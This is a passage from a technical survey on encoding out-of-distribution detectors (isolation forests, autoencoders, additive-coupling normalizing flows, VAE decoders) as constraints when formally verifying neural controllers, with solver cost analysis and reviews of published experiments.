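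Shi and colleagues' rule is also stricter than the standard forest's. Zhu and Burer point out that an isolation forest normally judges an input by its average path length over all trees, whereas this rule rejects an input if its path in any one tree is too short. If D = 5 and an input reaches depth 3 in one of two trees and depth 9 in the other, its average depth is 6, so a rule that compares the average with D accepts it, but this rule rejects it. In a forest of a hundred trees, one unlucky cut in a single tree can cause a familiar input to be rejected.

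The average is just as easy to encode. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) both do so. They look for counterfactual explanations, changes to an input that would alter a model's decision, and they use the forest to keep the altered input plausible. With T trees, the constraint is

(1/T) Σ_t Σ_ℓ (depth_tℓ + q(m_tℓ)) b_tℓ ≥ H,

where m_tℓ is the number of training samples left in the leaf and H is the shortest average path that the detector accepts. The correction q(m) is the average path length in a binary search tree built from m samples. It makes up for the splits that the tree would still have needed to separate those samples. Since depth_tℓ and q(m_tℓ) are known numbers, this is a single linear inequality.

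### Normalizing flows

Write φ for the flow that maps data to latent variables, to keep it apart from the autoencoder g. The change-of-variables rule follows from the fact that probability is neither lost nor gained along the way. Take a tiny region of volume δ around v. The flow maps it to a region of volume |det J(v)|·δ around φ(v), and both regions hold the same probability:

p(v)·δ = p_Z(φ(v))·|det J(v)|·δ.

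Cancelling δ and taking logarithms gives the score

s(v) = −log p_Z(φ(v)) − log|det J(v)|.

A solver has to represent φ and both terms of this score.

Many flows use *affine coupling*. Each layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, leaves a alone, and rescales and shifts b by amounts that depend on a:

a′ = a, b′ = b·exp(σ(a)) + m(a).

The products are entry by entry. The exponential keeps the scale nonzero, so the layer stays invertible. Even if σ and m are ReLU networks, the layer multiplies one part of the input by an exponential that depends on the other part, so linear arithmetic cannot express it. The layer's log-determinant also varies with a, because it is the sum of the entries of σ(a).

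Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, write that standard verifiers do not support affine coupling. They therefore replaced the input-dependent scale with a fixed vector and the shift network with one fully connected layer, which made the coupling no more expressive than a single fully connected layer.

*Additive coupling* gives up less. It drops the scale but keeps a full network for the shift:

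a′ = a, b′ = b + m(a).

The matrix of partial derivatives is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1 for any m. The inverse, b = b′ − m(a′), uses the same network. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise affine, that is, linear plus a constant on each of finitely many regions. Invertible affine maps between the layers mix the entries, so each coupling can change entries that the previous one left unchanged. The whole flow then has a constant determinant κ, which makes it a *uniformly scaling flow*.

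A constant determinant shifts every score by the same amount, so a query can leave it out. A determinant that varies with the input can change the order of the scores. Suppose a one-dimensional flow has φ(v) = v for negative v and φ(v) = 10v for positive v, with latent density p_Z(z) = ½e^(−|z|). The points −0.05 and 0.05 map to −0.05 and 0.5. The second lies farther from the latent centre but has the higher density, 3.03 compared with 0.48. A constraint on latent distance alone would treat the denser point as less familiar.

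Constant scaling also connects flows to Deep SVDD. If the latent distribution is a Gaussian with centre c and variance ½ in every direction, the score of a uniformly scaling flow is Deep SVDD's score, ‖φ(v) − c‖², plus a constant. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) proves that training such a flow by maximum likelihood amounts to Deep SVDD training with the extra term −log|det J|. This term grows without limit as the flow shrinks the data toward a point, so it rules out Deep SVDD's collapse. The score still contains a square because the latent distribution is Gaussian.

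### VeriFlow

In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) removed the square by using a different latent distribution. Their construction turns a density threshold into a linear constraint in four steps.

It begins with a *radial* base distribution, one whose density at z depends only on a norm of z. Examples are the Gaussian, which is radial in the Euclidean norm, and the Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁), which is radial in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values). The construction relies on the density falling steadily as the norm grows, as it does in both cases.

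The next step is to describe the dense part of the latent space with an *upper density level set*, which contains every point whose density exceeds some value. Let U(q) be the level set that has probability q. Since the density falls as the norm grows, U(q) is a ball around the origin, and its radius r(q) is the q-quantile of the norm of a random latent sample.

Then a short argument carries the ball over to the data. In a uniformly scaling flow

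log p(v) = log p_Z(φ(v)) + log|κ|,

so p(v) exceeds a value t exactly when p_Z(φ(v)) exceeds t/|κ|. Each level set of the data is therefore the image of a level set of the latent distribution. The two have the same probability, because the flow carries probability along with the points. The textbook version of the change-of-variables rule needs a differentiable φ, and a ReLU network has kinks. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove that the rule still holds on each affine region.

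Putting these facts together, v belongs to the densest part of the data with probability q exactly when, up to the boundary,

‖φ(v)‖ ≤ r(q).

With the L1 or L∞ norm, this is linear in the flow's outputs, and φ consists of weighted sums and ReLUs. The whole detector therefore uses only arithmetic that ReLU solvers already support.

For example, suppose that in the recordings the control scatters around max(0, x). A single additive coupling layer captures this:

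φ(x, u) = (x, u − max(0, x)).

For a two-dimensional Laplace distribution, the probability that the L1 norm is below r is 1 − (1 + r)e^(−r), which reaches 95% at r = 4.74. The acceptance constraint is

|x| + |u − max(0, x)| ≤ 4.74.

The pair (3, 3) scores 3 and passes. The pair (3, −1) scores 7 and fails, while (−3, −1) scores 4 and passes. The control −1 is therefore acceptable in state −3 but not in state 3.

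The 95% refers to the learned distribution. If the flow fits badly, the real share of familiar transitions inside the set may be quite different. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore allow the radius to be recalibrated so that the desired share of a held-out sample falls inside the set. As with other calibrated thresholds, recalibration controls only false rejections.

The flow is a chain of blocks. Each block applies an invertible affine map, then an additive coupling, then the inverse of the same affine map. The determinants of the two affine maps cancel, but the maps let the coupling act along learned directions instead of individual coordinates. A final affine map sets the overall scale.

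Because its scaling is constant, the flow can bend space but cannot compress one part of it more than another. VeriFlow partly compensates by learning the distribution of the latent norm. The accepted set must also be in one piece, because the latent ball is in one piece and the inverse flow is continuous. If the recordings form two separate clusters, such as a machine idling and the same machine at full load, a set that reaches both must contain a path of unrecorded pairs between them. A one-class support vector machine can accept both clusters and exclude the region between them.

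The choice of norm depends on the solver. An L∞ ball is a box, the natural starting point for bound propagation, while an L1 ball has slanted faces that some bound propagation tools cannot represent exactly. In the 2024 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues nevertheless kept L1 because their first experiments with L∞ suggested problems with fit quality. The same version shows that, with a Laplace base, the log density is still piecewise affine when the flow's determinant changes from region to region. A ReLU solver could therefore handle such a detector too, but it would have to track the determinant as an additional term that varies by region, and the accepted set would no longer be a simple ball in latent space.

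### Rejection in the exit query

The exit query searches for an accepted pair that leads to a rejected one, so it also needs the opposite constraint, s(v) > τ, which is often harder to write. In the L1 encoding, for example, the variables e_i only have to be at least as large as the real deviations. That is safe when their sum must stay small. When the sum must be large, the solver can inflate the e_i until any pair counts as rejected, so the exit query can return exits that don't exist. The query then needs the exact absolute value, |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), which adds ReLUs.

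| Detector | To accept a pair | To reject a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, L∞ distance | linear inequalities | a choice of one entry that deviates too much |
| Autoencoder or flow, L1 norm | linear inequalities with extra variables | exact absolute values, each with two cases |
| Autoencoder or Deep SVDD, squared distance | convex quadratic constraint | non-convex quadratic constraint |
| One-class support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | non-convex, with exponentials | non-convex, with exponentials |
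| Isolation forest, every tree deep enough | no shallow leaf | at least one shallow leaf |

Approximations also have to change direction between the accepting and rejecting sides. A query can safely overestimate an input's similarity to the data on the accepting side, but it has to underestimate that similarity on the rejecting side, where an overestimate could miss a real exit.

### Generating inputs instead of testing them

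All the encodings so far test a pair that comes from elsewhere in the query. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, generate the inputs instead. They train a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), an autoencoder whose codes approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, and keep only its decoder M. They then place M before the network N under verification and ask whether

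P(N(M(z))) holds for every z in [−c, c]^k,

where k is the length of the code. The solver searches over codes, so every input that reaches N is something the decoder can produce. If the solver finds a violation at some z, then M(z) is the counterexample. This arrangement is a *generator prefix*.

Toledo and colleagues wanted to cover all codes within a distance c of the centre. The verifiers they used did not accept quadratic constraints, so they used the cube that encloses this ball. The difference is small in two dimensions but grows quickly, and in 12 dimensions the ball fills about 0.03% of the cube. They also state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single Gaussian variable. With 100 latent variables, the cube still covers about 99.994%, but the ball covers almost nothing, because a typical sample lies about 10 from the centre. VeriFlow avoids this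 mistake by taking the radius from the distribution of the norm.

An invertible flow gives the same accepted set whether it tests pairs or generates them. Each pair v has exactly one code φ(v), so the pairs with ‖φ(v)‖ ≤ r are those that φ⁻¹ produces from codes in the ball of radius r. Abu Zaid and colleagues use the generating direction in their pipeline, and with additive coupling both directions need the same networks.

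A VAE decoder behaves differently because its code is shorter than its output. If k is 2 and v has 12 entries, the decoder's outputs form a two-dimensional surface in a 12-dimensional space, and a real recording will almost never lie exactly on it. In the small autoencoder above, the decoder produces only pairs of the form (c, c). The recorded pair (0.5, 0.6) passes the test at ε = 0.1, but no code generates it. A proof about the decoder's outputs may therefore fail to cover even the training data. Hanspal and Lomuscio also object that if a decoder has not learned to reproduce some variation in the data, the verification does not cover that variation, and the result may wrongly suggest that the network is robust to it.

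A control loop makes the mismatch worse. Toledo and colleagues' method is for a single network whose input is free. In an unrolled loop, only x₀ is free, and the controller and the plant model fix everything after it. There is nothing left for a generator to choose at the later steps. A query could still include one by demanding that

M(z_t) = (x_t, π(x_t))

for some code z_t at every step. With an invertible flow, exactly one code satisfies this equation, and finding it means computing φ(x_t, π(x_t)). The generator has become a test again.

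With a VAE decoder the equations usually have no solution, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable" whether or not the controller is safe. Suppose the controller in the small example is π(x) = 0.5x. The decoder produces only pairs in which state and control are equal, so x = 0 is the only state that satisfies both the decoder and the controller. The query therefore excludes every trajectory that passes through any other state, and almost any safety property holds vacuously. Under the same controller, the autoencoder test at ε = 0.1 accepts the states from −0.1 to 0.4.

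The query can relax the equation by requiring only that (x_t, π(x_t)) differ from M(z_t) by at most ε in each entry, with the solver choosing the code z_t. This accepts every pair that passes the autoencoder test and whose code lies in the cube. It may also accept others, because the solver may find a better code than the encoder would. This method cannot reject a pair, because the query would have to state that no code decodes to within ε of the pair, and VNN-LIB assertions cannot contain the quantifier this requires. A safety query can therefore use a VAE decoder in this form, but the exit query needs a detector that computes its score directly from the pair.

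## How much the detector enlarges the query

A ten-step query contains ten copies of the detector, one for each pair whose prediction counts. The extra computation depends on the detector's size and on how well the solver can use the constraint.

### A count for one loop

The sizes here are illustrative. The example loop has 4 state variables, 1 control and a horizon of 10 steps. The controller has 128 ReLUs and the plant model has 256, so the unrolled query has 3,840 ReLUs without a detector.

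| Detector | Added at each step | Whole query |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 3,840 ReLUs |
| Autoencoder with 64 ReLUs | 64 ReLUs | 4,480 ReLUs (+17%) |
| Flow with four additive blocks of 64 ReLUs | 256 ReLUs | 6,400 ReLUs (+67%) |
| One-class support vector machine, 500 support vectors | 500 exponentials | 3,840 ReLUs and 5,000 exponentials |
| Isolation forest, 100 trees with up to 256 leaves | up to 25,600 leaf choices | 3,840 ReLUs and up to 256,000 leaf choices |

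The autoencoder can be small because it compresses only five numbers. The flow is larger because each block has its own shift network. The affine maps between the blocks add multiplications but no extra cases to check.

These figures are for the longest safety query. The check that the accepted set is invariant covers a single step, so it is much smaller, but it uses the detector twice, once to accept a pair and once to reject the next one. The check has 640 ReLUs with the autoencoder and 1,024 with the flow, and half of the latter belong to the detector.

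### Why the count is not the cost

In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, so the autoencoder's 640 ReLUs would multiply it by 2⁶⁴⁰. This factor has no practical meaning, since most of the cases it counts never arise. If solvers had to work through every case, they could not finish even the original query, which has 2³⁸⁴⁰ cases.

Bounds rule out many of them, and geometry rules out many more, because only the four entries of x₀ are free. If the controller has one hidden layer, its 128 ReLUs at the first step can divide a four-dimensional space into at most about 11 million regions, far fewer than 2¹²⁸. Later layers and steps divide the space further, but the detector never adds a free variable. A solver that branches by splitting the initial set still splits it in four dimensions. (A generator prefix at every step, in the relaxed form described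 earlier, would add new latent variables each time.)

The forest's count is misleading for the same reason. A hundred trees with 256 leaves each have at most 25,500 cuts. Spread evenly over the five entries of a pair, these cuts divide the space into about 2⁶² boxes. That is still a large number, but it is far smaller than the 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰ settings of 25,600 independent binary variables.

The location of the extra neurons also matters. A longer horizon loosens the bounds by deepening the network, but a detector is a side branch whose output isn't used later in the loop, so it doesn't loosen the bounds on later states. However, a detector at step 9 receives a state that the solver has bounded only loosely, so most of the detector's ReLUs may be undecided.

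Finally, the constraint can make the rest of the query easier to solve. In the earlier example with the law x′ = 1.5x, a starting state of up to 0.8 gives an upper bound of 46 after ten steps. If the solver uses the fact that every accepted state is at most 1, the bound never exceeds 1.5. In a neural plant model, the smaller range would keep more ReLU inputs to one sign. A detector can add hundreds of neurons and still shorten the search, provided the solver can use the constraint to tighten its bounds.

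### Why forward bound propagation ignores the constraint

Bound propagation works from the inputs to the outputs. The acceptance constraint restricts the detector's score, which is an output, so it comes too late to affect the bounds on anything else.

The small autoencoder from the previous section computes c = max(0, (x + u)/2) and accepts a pair (x, u) if x and u are both within 0.1 of c. Accepted pairs therefore satisfy |x − u| ≤ 0.2. Suppose the plant model is x′ = x − u, the unsafe set is x′ ≥ 0.5, and both x and u range from −1 to 1. Then x′ is at most 0.2 for every accepted pair, so no accepted pair is unsafe.

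Forward propagation gives an upper bound of 2 for x′, so the box may contain unsafe pairs. It also shows that the box may contain accepted pairs. Both results are correct, but they don't rule out a pair that is both unsafe and accepted, even though none exists. The solver therefore has to split the box until every piece is either entirely rejected or entirely safe. This is easy with two variables, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

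Ideally, the solver would be given the accepted set as a region of the input space. This region is a *preimage*, the set of all inputs that a function maps to given outputs. Computing it exactly is not realistic. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) states that this takes time exponential in the number of neurons. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, note that the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. They use random decision trees to find regions that have the desired output with high confidence, but a proof built on such regions would be statistical too.

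A safety query needs only a region that contains the accepted set. The exit query looks for rejected pairs, so it needs a region that lies inside the accepted set, because everything outside such a region includes all rejected pairs. The 2023 method computes these inner regions as unions of polytopes.

### Carrying the constraint back to the input

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) computes a region that contains all the relevant inputs. It represents sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of all points m + Gβ, where m is a centre, G is a matrix and every entry of β lies between −1 and 1. This makes it the projection, or shadow, of a cube of β values. Passing the set through the network changes only the projection, so inputs and outputs share the coordinates β, and a constraint on the output can be rewritten as a constraint on the input.

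In the example, x = β₁ and u = β₂. The ReLU's input is z = 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the ReLU is undecided. The method replaces it with a line of slope ½ and a new coordinate β₃ for the approximation error:

c = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25β₃ = 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂ + 0.25 + 0.25β₃.

One part of the acceptance constraint is x − c ≤ 0.1. In the shared coordinates it becomes

0.75β₁ − 0.25β₂ − 0.25β₃ ≤ 0.35.

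The error coordinate β₃ doesn't correspond to any input, so the method assumes the value that makes the constraint weakest, which here is β₃ = 1. The constraint becomes 0.75β₁ − 0.25β₂ ≤ 0.6. The same steps turn c − u ≤ 0.1 into 0.25β₁ − 0.75β₂ ≤ 0.1. Adding the two inequalities gives β₁ − β₂ ≤ 0.7, so x′ is at most 0.7 instead of 2.

This does not yet prove safety, but the solver can repeat the procedure. Another part of the acceptance constraint, c − x ≤ 0.1, becomes −0.75β₁ + 0.25β₂ ≤ 0.1. Adding this to the inequality from c − u ≤ 0.1 shows that z is at least −0.2. A different line fits the ReLU more closely over the range from −0.2 to 1, and a second pass lowers the bound on x′ to about 0.37. This is below 0.5, which proves safety without any case splits. A third pass does not lower the bound further, because the range of z no longer changes. The solver would have to split the ReLU into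 its two cases to reach the true maximum of 0.2.

For a network of any size, write the output as y = m + Gβ + Eη, where η collects the error coordinates. An output constraint Ay ≤ b then implies

AGβ ≤ b − Am + |AE|·**1**,

where |AE| contains absolute values and **1** is a vector of ones. The last term is the allowance for approximation errors. If it is large, the constraint removes little or nothing from the input set.

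Koller and colleagues designed the method to propagate the unsafe set backward, not a detector's threshold. But if one network outputs both the score and the next state, A can include both the acceptance constraint and the unsafe set. The refined input set then contains every possible violation. It no longer covers everything the network can output, but a safety query doesn't need that coverage.

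In tests, refinement lowered the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and from 4,402 to 1,529 on sentence classifiers. Each iteration took longer, up to 303 milliseconds instead of 119 on the aircraft networks, but the slowest aircraft property still finished in less than half the time. None of these queries contained a detector. The number of subproblems is still exponential in the worst case.

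### Multipliers

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, had earlier added output constraints to ordinary bound propagation. Their method, INVPROP, gives each constraint an adjustable multiplier γ ≥ 0, much as Beta-CROWN does for the conditions that branching creates. For an accepted pair, 0.1 − x + c and 0.1 − c + u are both at least zero, so

x − u ≤ (x − u) + γ₁(0.1 − x + c) + γ₂(0.1 − c + u).

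With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, everything on the right cancels except 0.2. Because c drops out, the method finds the exact maximum in one step without approximating the ReLU. The zonotope method did not find this cancellation because it removed the error coordinate from each inequality separately. This example is unusually favourable. In a real network the terms cancel only partly, and the solver searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent.

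INVPROP also tightens the bounds on neurons inside the network. A constraint on the output can narrow the range of a neuron in the first layer, which can then improve the bounds in later layers, so the solver has to go over the layers repeatedly. The time grows with the square of the depth, whereas the time for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. For an unrolled loop, doubling the horizon would roughly quadruple the time. Kotha and colleagues suggest using the output constraints only for layers near the output. In a query with a detector at every step, that could mean using each acceptance constraint only for the detector itself and the step just before it.

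INVPROP was tested on a ten-step control loop with two state variables, written as a network of 21 layers. The task was to enclose all starting states that lead to an obstacle. INVPROP's region had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with about 4,000 times for an earlier method based on linear programming.

Another test directly used a detector, a small classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar inputs. The task was to enclose the set of inputs that the classifier treats as familiar. After splitting the input space into four parts, INVPROP found a region with 1.14 times the true volume in 12 seconds. Without splitting, the ratio was 4.39. A mixed-integer solver needed 26 minutes to reach 1.47. These results are encouraging for acceptance constraints, but the input had only two dimensions, and the method is less suitable for complicated shapes in higher dimensions.

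The same detector appears at every step of an unrolled loop, so an engineer could enclose its accepted set once and add the enclosure to the query as linear constraints on each pair (x_t, u_t). These constraints are redundant, so they don't change the answer, but they bound every state before the solver analyzes the detector itself.

### Clipping

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) makes the backward step fast enough to repeat for millions of subproblems. Bound propagation already produces linear bounds in terms of the input, and the method reuses these as constraints in two ways. *Relaxed clipping* uses a simple formula to shrink the input box as far as possible without losing any point that satisfies a constraint. *Complete clipping* uses the constraint itself to tighten the bounds of individual neurons.

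In the example, the accepted pairs form a narrow diagonal strip. Any box that contains the strip must reach from about (−0.1, −0.1) to (1, 1), and in that box x − u can still be as large as 1.1. Relaxed clipping therefore can't prove safety without splitting, however often the solver repeats it. Complete clipping can use the two slanted inequalities from the zonotope calculation to bring the bound close to 0.7 in a few rounds. Recorded controls usually depend on the state, so accepted sets in control are likely to be slanted or curved too.

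Clipping can also determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive. In a two-neuron example from Zhou and colleagues, the second neuron has an upper bound of 5. Once the solver assumes that the first neuron is inactive, complete clipping lowers this bound to −3, so the second neuron must also be inactive and needs no split.

The measurements confirm that the number of subproblems in a search is a poor guide to how long the search takes. On a benchmark of stability proofs for neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5 million, but reduced the total time by only 27%. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the time by 80%. The relaxed version was faster on that benchmark, although it left more subproblems.

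The most relevant tests are three control tasks, one with a pole balanced on a cart and two with a drone in a vertical plane. Each task uses a trained Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the target that should fall at every step. The proof covers only the states in a large box where V lies in a given range. This condition has the same form as an acceptance constraint, since V is a trained function of the state. α,β-CROWN solved none of the tasks within three days without clipping, but it solved all three with complete clipping, taking about 29 hours on the harder drone task. A constraint of this kind can therefore determine whether a proof is feasible, but the proof may still take more than a day for a system with six state variables.

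The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), comes even closer to a query with a learned plant model. It combines a neural controller, a ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's dynamics, and the condition that V(x) lies between two values. Replacing V with a detector's score would give a one-step query with an acceptance constraint. However, the whole benchmark network has only 275 parameters, fewer than many autoencoders would need.

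### Several networks in one query

An engineer also has to give the solver the controller, the plant model and the detector together, and support for this is recent and uneven.

Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Marabou, a satisfiability-based solver that grew out of Reluplex. Abu Zaid and colleagues used its successor, Marabou 2, because α,β-CROWN did not accept a specification with several networks. Marabou 2 accepted such queries, but they report that it behaved erratically on them, so they replaced the intended high-density set with a small box that contained less than 1% of it.

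Marabou entered the competition in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026. CAISAR, an open-source platform for writing specifications, was not an entrant either. It translates properties, including properties of several networks, into queries for existing solvers rather than solving them itself.

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB removed the limit in the format, and solvers increasingly support it. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 file. The solvers could read most of these files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they didn't support. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year. Until then, an engineer who writes a query with three networks should check that the chosen solver supports it, because there may be no version 1.0 file to fall back on.

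The usual workaround is to merge everything into one network file, as several competition benchmarks do. One joins an image generator to a second network that estimates a distance from the generated image. Another joins an image generator to an aircraft taxiing controller. The property in the taxiing benchmark compares the output with the input, which the old format could not express, so the benchmark includes a connection that copies the input to the output layer.

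The same technique works for an autoencoder. In the ten-step loop, the merged network takes x₀ as input and contains ten copies of the controller, the plant model and the detector. A direct connection carries each pair past the autoencoder to a final linear layer, which subtracts the reconstruction from the pair. The network's 54 outputs are the five deviations for each of the ten steps and the four entries of x₁₀. With the L∞ distance, the detector accepts all ten pairs exactly when all 50 deviations lie between −ε and ε. If the unsafe set is a box, the whole query consists of simple limits on the inputs and outputs, which even the old format can express.

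Agate, a new entrant in 2026, automates a similar step. It turns a network and its specification into a single model that encodes whether a violation exists. It is an early version and finished last of 13 tools.

Merging lets a solver read the query but doesn't ensure that it uses the constraint well. A violation now has to satisfy more than a hundred output conditions at once. A solver that checks them one at a time has the same difficulty as in the square example, where neither the acceptance constraint nor the unsafe set could be ruled out alone. INVPROP was designed for such combinations, and α,β-CROWN now includes it. On an object-detection benchmark whose violations also combine several output conditions, α,β-CROWN without INVPROP proved 48 of the 116 harder properties within five minutes each. With INVPROP, it proved six more.

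Merging also means that a reported counterexample may contain a pair that the detector narrowly rejects. The 2026 competition requires a counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly but allows an error of 0.0001 in the output conditions, and in a merged query the acceptance constraint is an output condition. Engineers can catch such pairs by running the detector separately on every pair in the counterexample.

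## Experiments with a detector inside the solver

The first experiments with such queries used image classifiers. Each query concerns one network and one image, so there is no unrolling. These experiments can show whether solvers can handle an added detector or generator and whether it improves the counterexamples, but they provide no evidence about trajectories. More evidence comes from engineers who optimize over trained models and use validity domains to keep the solution near the data. They often test on functions whose true values they know, so they can measure the model's error at the point the search returns.

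### Counterexamples that resemble the data

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and ten classes of German traffic signs. In 2,000 of the tasks, the detector was an autoencoder, and the property to verify was that the classifier has high confidence whenever it assigns an image to class c and the autoencoder accepts that image. For these tasks, they combined ten thresholds for the reconstruction error, from 0.05 to 0.14, with twenty levels of required confidence, and ran each combination with five sets of networks.

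The classifier and the autoencoder were both tiny, each with a single hidden layer of 10 neurons. The digit images had 14 × 14 pixels and the sign images 16 × 16. Each task ran on a laptop with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Xie and colleagues wanted to show that an existing solver could handle such queries and that the counterexamples would be more informative. They stress that they were not interested in speed or scale.

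All 2,000 queries with an autoencoder ended in a counterexample, so these runs don't show how long a solver needs to prove that no accepted image violates the property, which is usually the slow part. The violations are unsurprising, because nobody had trained the classifiers to satisfy the property.

To see what the autoencoder contributed, Xie and colleagues removed it and checked the same property on the MNIST classifiers. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. They consider the two counterexamples they print from queries with the autoencoder substantially more meaningful, though this is a judgement by eye of a few selected images.

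They also don't report how many real digits the autoencoder accepts. Under the L∞ distance, it rejects an image if any pixel is off by more than the threshold, so a code of ten numbers has to reproduce all 196 pixels to within that threshold. Many ordinary digits probably fail. If so, the queries covered only a small part of the data they were meant to represent.

Toledo and colleagues measured the resemblance instead of judging it by eye. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 20 properties, such as "if the classifier picks sneaker, it ranks sandal above shirt". They ran four falsifiers and three verifiers, with and without a decoder as a generator prefix. The falsifiers search for violations with gradient-based attacks and can't prove that a property holds. Each tool ran five times on every property, or 100 times in each setting.

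Their measure uses a second, larger variational autoencoder with 100 latent variables, which reconstructs each counterexample 100 times. The score is the average structural similarity between the image and its reconstructions. The median score was below 0.1 for counterexamples found without the decoder and above 0.6 for those found with it.

The difference is large, but the measure favours the decoder. Both models are variational autoencoders trained on the same kind of picture, so one should reconstruct the other's output well. The counterexamples found with the decoder even tended to score higher than the median for real test images. Since they can hardly look more like clothing than photographs of clothing do, the score must partly depend on how simple and typical a picture is. A follow-up with 90 decoder configurations supports this. Decoders with only one or two latent variables had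 slightly higher scores, which Toledo and colleagues attribute mainly to a less diverse set of images.

The last test is closer to control. It uses DroNet, a network with about 475,000 neurons that predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision from a drone's camera image. Each of ten properties limits the steering angle when the predicted collision probability lies in a certain range, with tighter limits for lower probabilities. The verifiers couldn't handle a network this large, so the test used only one falsifier. Without a generator, the falsifier found violations of all ten properties in all five runs, and none of these images scored above 0.11 for similarity. With a variational autoencoder's decoder, it found 28 violations of six properties, and with the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), it found 9 violations of two properties. Every violation found with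 either generator scored at least 0.42.

The network and the properties were the same each time, so the outcome depends heavily on the generator. An engineer who trained only the GAN would have seen no violation of eight properties, but the decoder produces violations of at least four of them. The decoder's images are blurrier, and the experiment can't show whether a drone's camera would ever record them.

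### Few queries ended in a proof

Xie and colleagues obtained proofs only on traffic-sign tasks without an autoencoder. In these tasks, the added network recognised one kind of sign, and the property was that the classifier agrees whenever the recogniser detects that sign. The solver proved this for every pair of networks. Xie and colleagues think this is because the images have low resolution. Some of the proofs may instead be vacuous, since the property also holds if a recogniser does not detect its sign on any input, and they report no check for this. On MNIST, the same kind of property failed in every task that the solver finished.

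Toledo and colleagues report that the verifier nnenum proved 25 problems once the decoder had narrowed the input space. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 must be runs rather than distinct properties. However, their appendix lists these runs as "unknown" and records no proofs by nnenum. One of the two accounts must be wrong, so the 25 proofs are doubtful.

The appendix also shows how the decoder affected the three verifiers. Each figure is out of 100 runs.

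| Verifier | Violations without decoder | Violations with decoder | Timeouts without decoder | Timeouts with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 59 | 7 | 40 | 93 |
| VeriNet | 49 | 2 | 51 | 98 |
| nnenum | 61 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

A query that covers fewer inputs should yield fewer violations. But Neurify and VeriNet rarely finished within the one-hour limit. Toledo and colleagues compare running times only for runs that found a counterexample, so their statement that the decoder had no major effect on running time does not account for the timeouts.

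The decoder has 24 hidden neurons and a sigmoid output layer. Most of the verifiers did not support sigmoids, so Toledo and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with two ReLUs per pixel. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, that adds 1,568 ReLUs, which may explain many of the timeouts. The same replacement would add only ten ReLUs to a decoder for the five-number pairs in the earlier example loop.

Even if the 25 proofs are real, they cover very little, because the decoder's outputs form only a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. Its 24 hidden ReLUs divide the latent square into at most 301 regions, and within each region every pixel is a linear function of the two latent variables, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The narrow coverage matters less for counterexamples, since a realistic violation is useful however small the set it came from.

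Abu Zaid and colleagues report a clearer proof in *VeriFlow*. They trained a flow with one coupling block on images of the digit zero and verified that a two-layer classifier with 91% test accuracy was robust over a whole set of images. This means that for every image in the set, the classifier gives the same answer for all images within a distance ε of it. The solver Marabou 2 proved this for ε = 0.001 in 3.7 seconds.

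The usual alternative is to prove robustness around one image at a time. In 3.7 seconds, Marabou 2 could do this for about 170 images and α,β-CROWN for about 160. For ε = 0.1, the classifier was not robust. In the time the single query took, Marabou 2 could find violations for about 23 images and α,β-CROWN for about 7.

These figures are for the small box, less than 1% of the intended set, that Abu Zaid and colleagues used because the solver behaved erratically. They drew the individual images from the same box, so the comparison is fair for that box, and they acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic for the full set. But they also suggest that the single query could take less time than individually checking more than 20% of a digit's roughly 1,000 MNIST test images. If the 1% refers to probability, the box holds fewer than ten of those 1,000 images, and checking ten individually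 would take about 0.2 seconds. The main advantage of the single query is that it covers every image in the box, including those that nobody has recorded.

The 2024 version of *VeriFlow* shows that verification can take much longer as the region grows. Abu Zaid and colleagues used digits of 10 × 10 pixels, a flow with three coupling layers and classifiers with up to 15 layers. They tried to prove that the classifier labels every image in a region as zero, using Marabou 2 and ERAN, an incomplete verifier that relies on over-approximation. The region lay within the densest 1% of the learned distribution. Verification time grew only linearly with classifier depth, and both tools finished within seconds. Marabou's time rose steeply as the region grew, reaching the 200-second limit on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

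Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou's initial bounds resolve most of the problem when the region is small but become too loose as it grows. ERAN's bounds were still tight enough on the larger region, so the timeout reflects Marabou's limits more than the difficulty of the property. This suggests that, for a control query, the size of the initial set may matter more than the number of neurons in the detector.

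### Testing whether a flow fits its data

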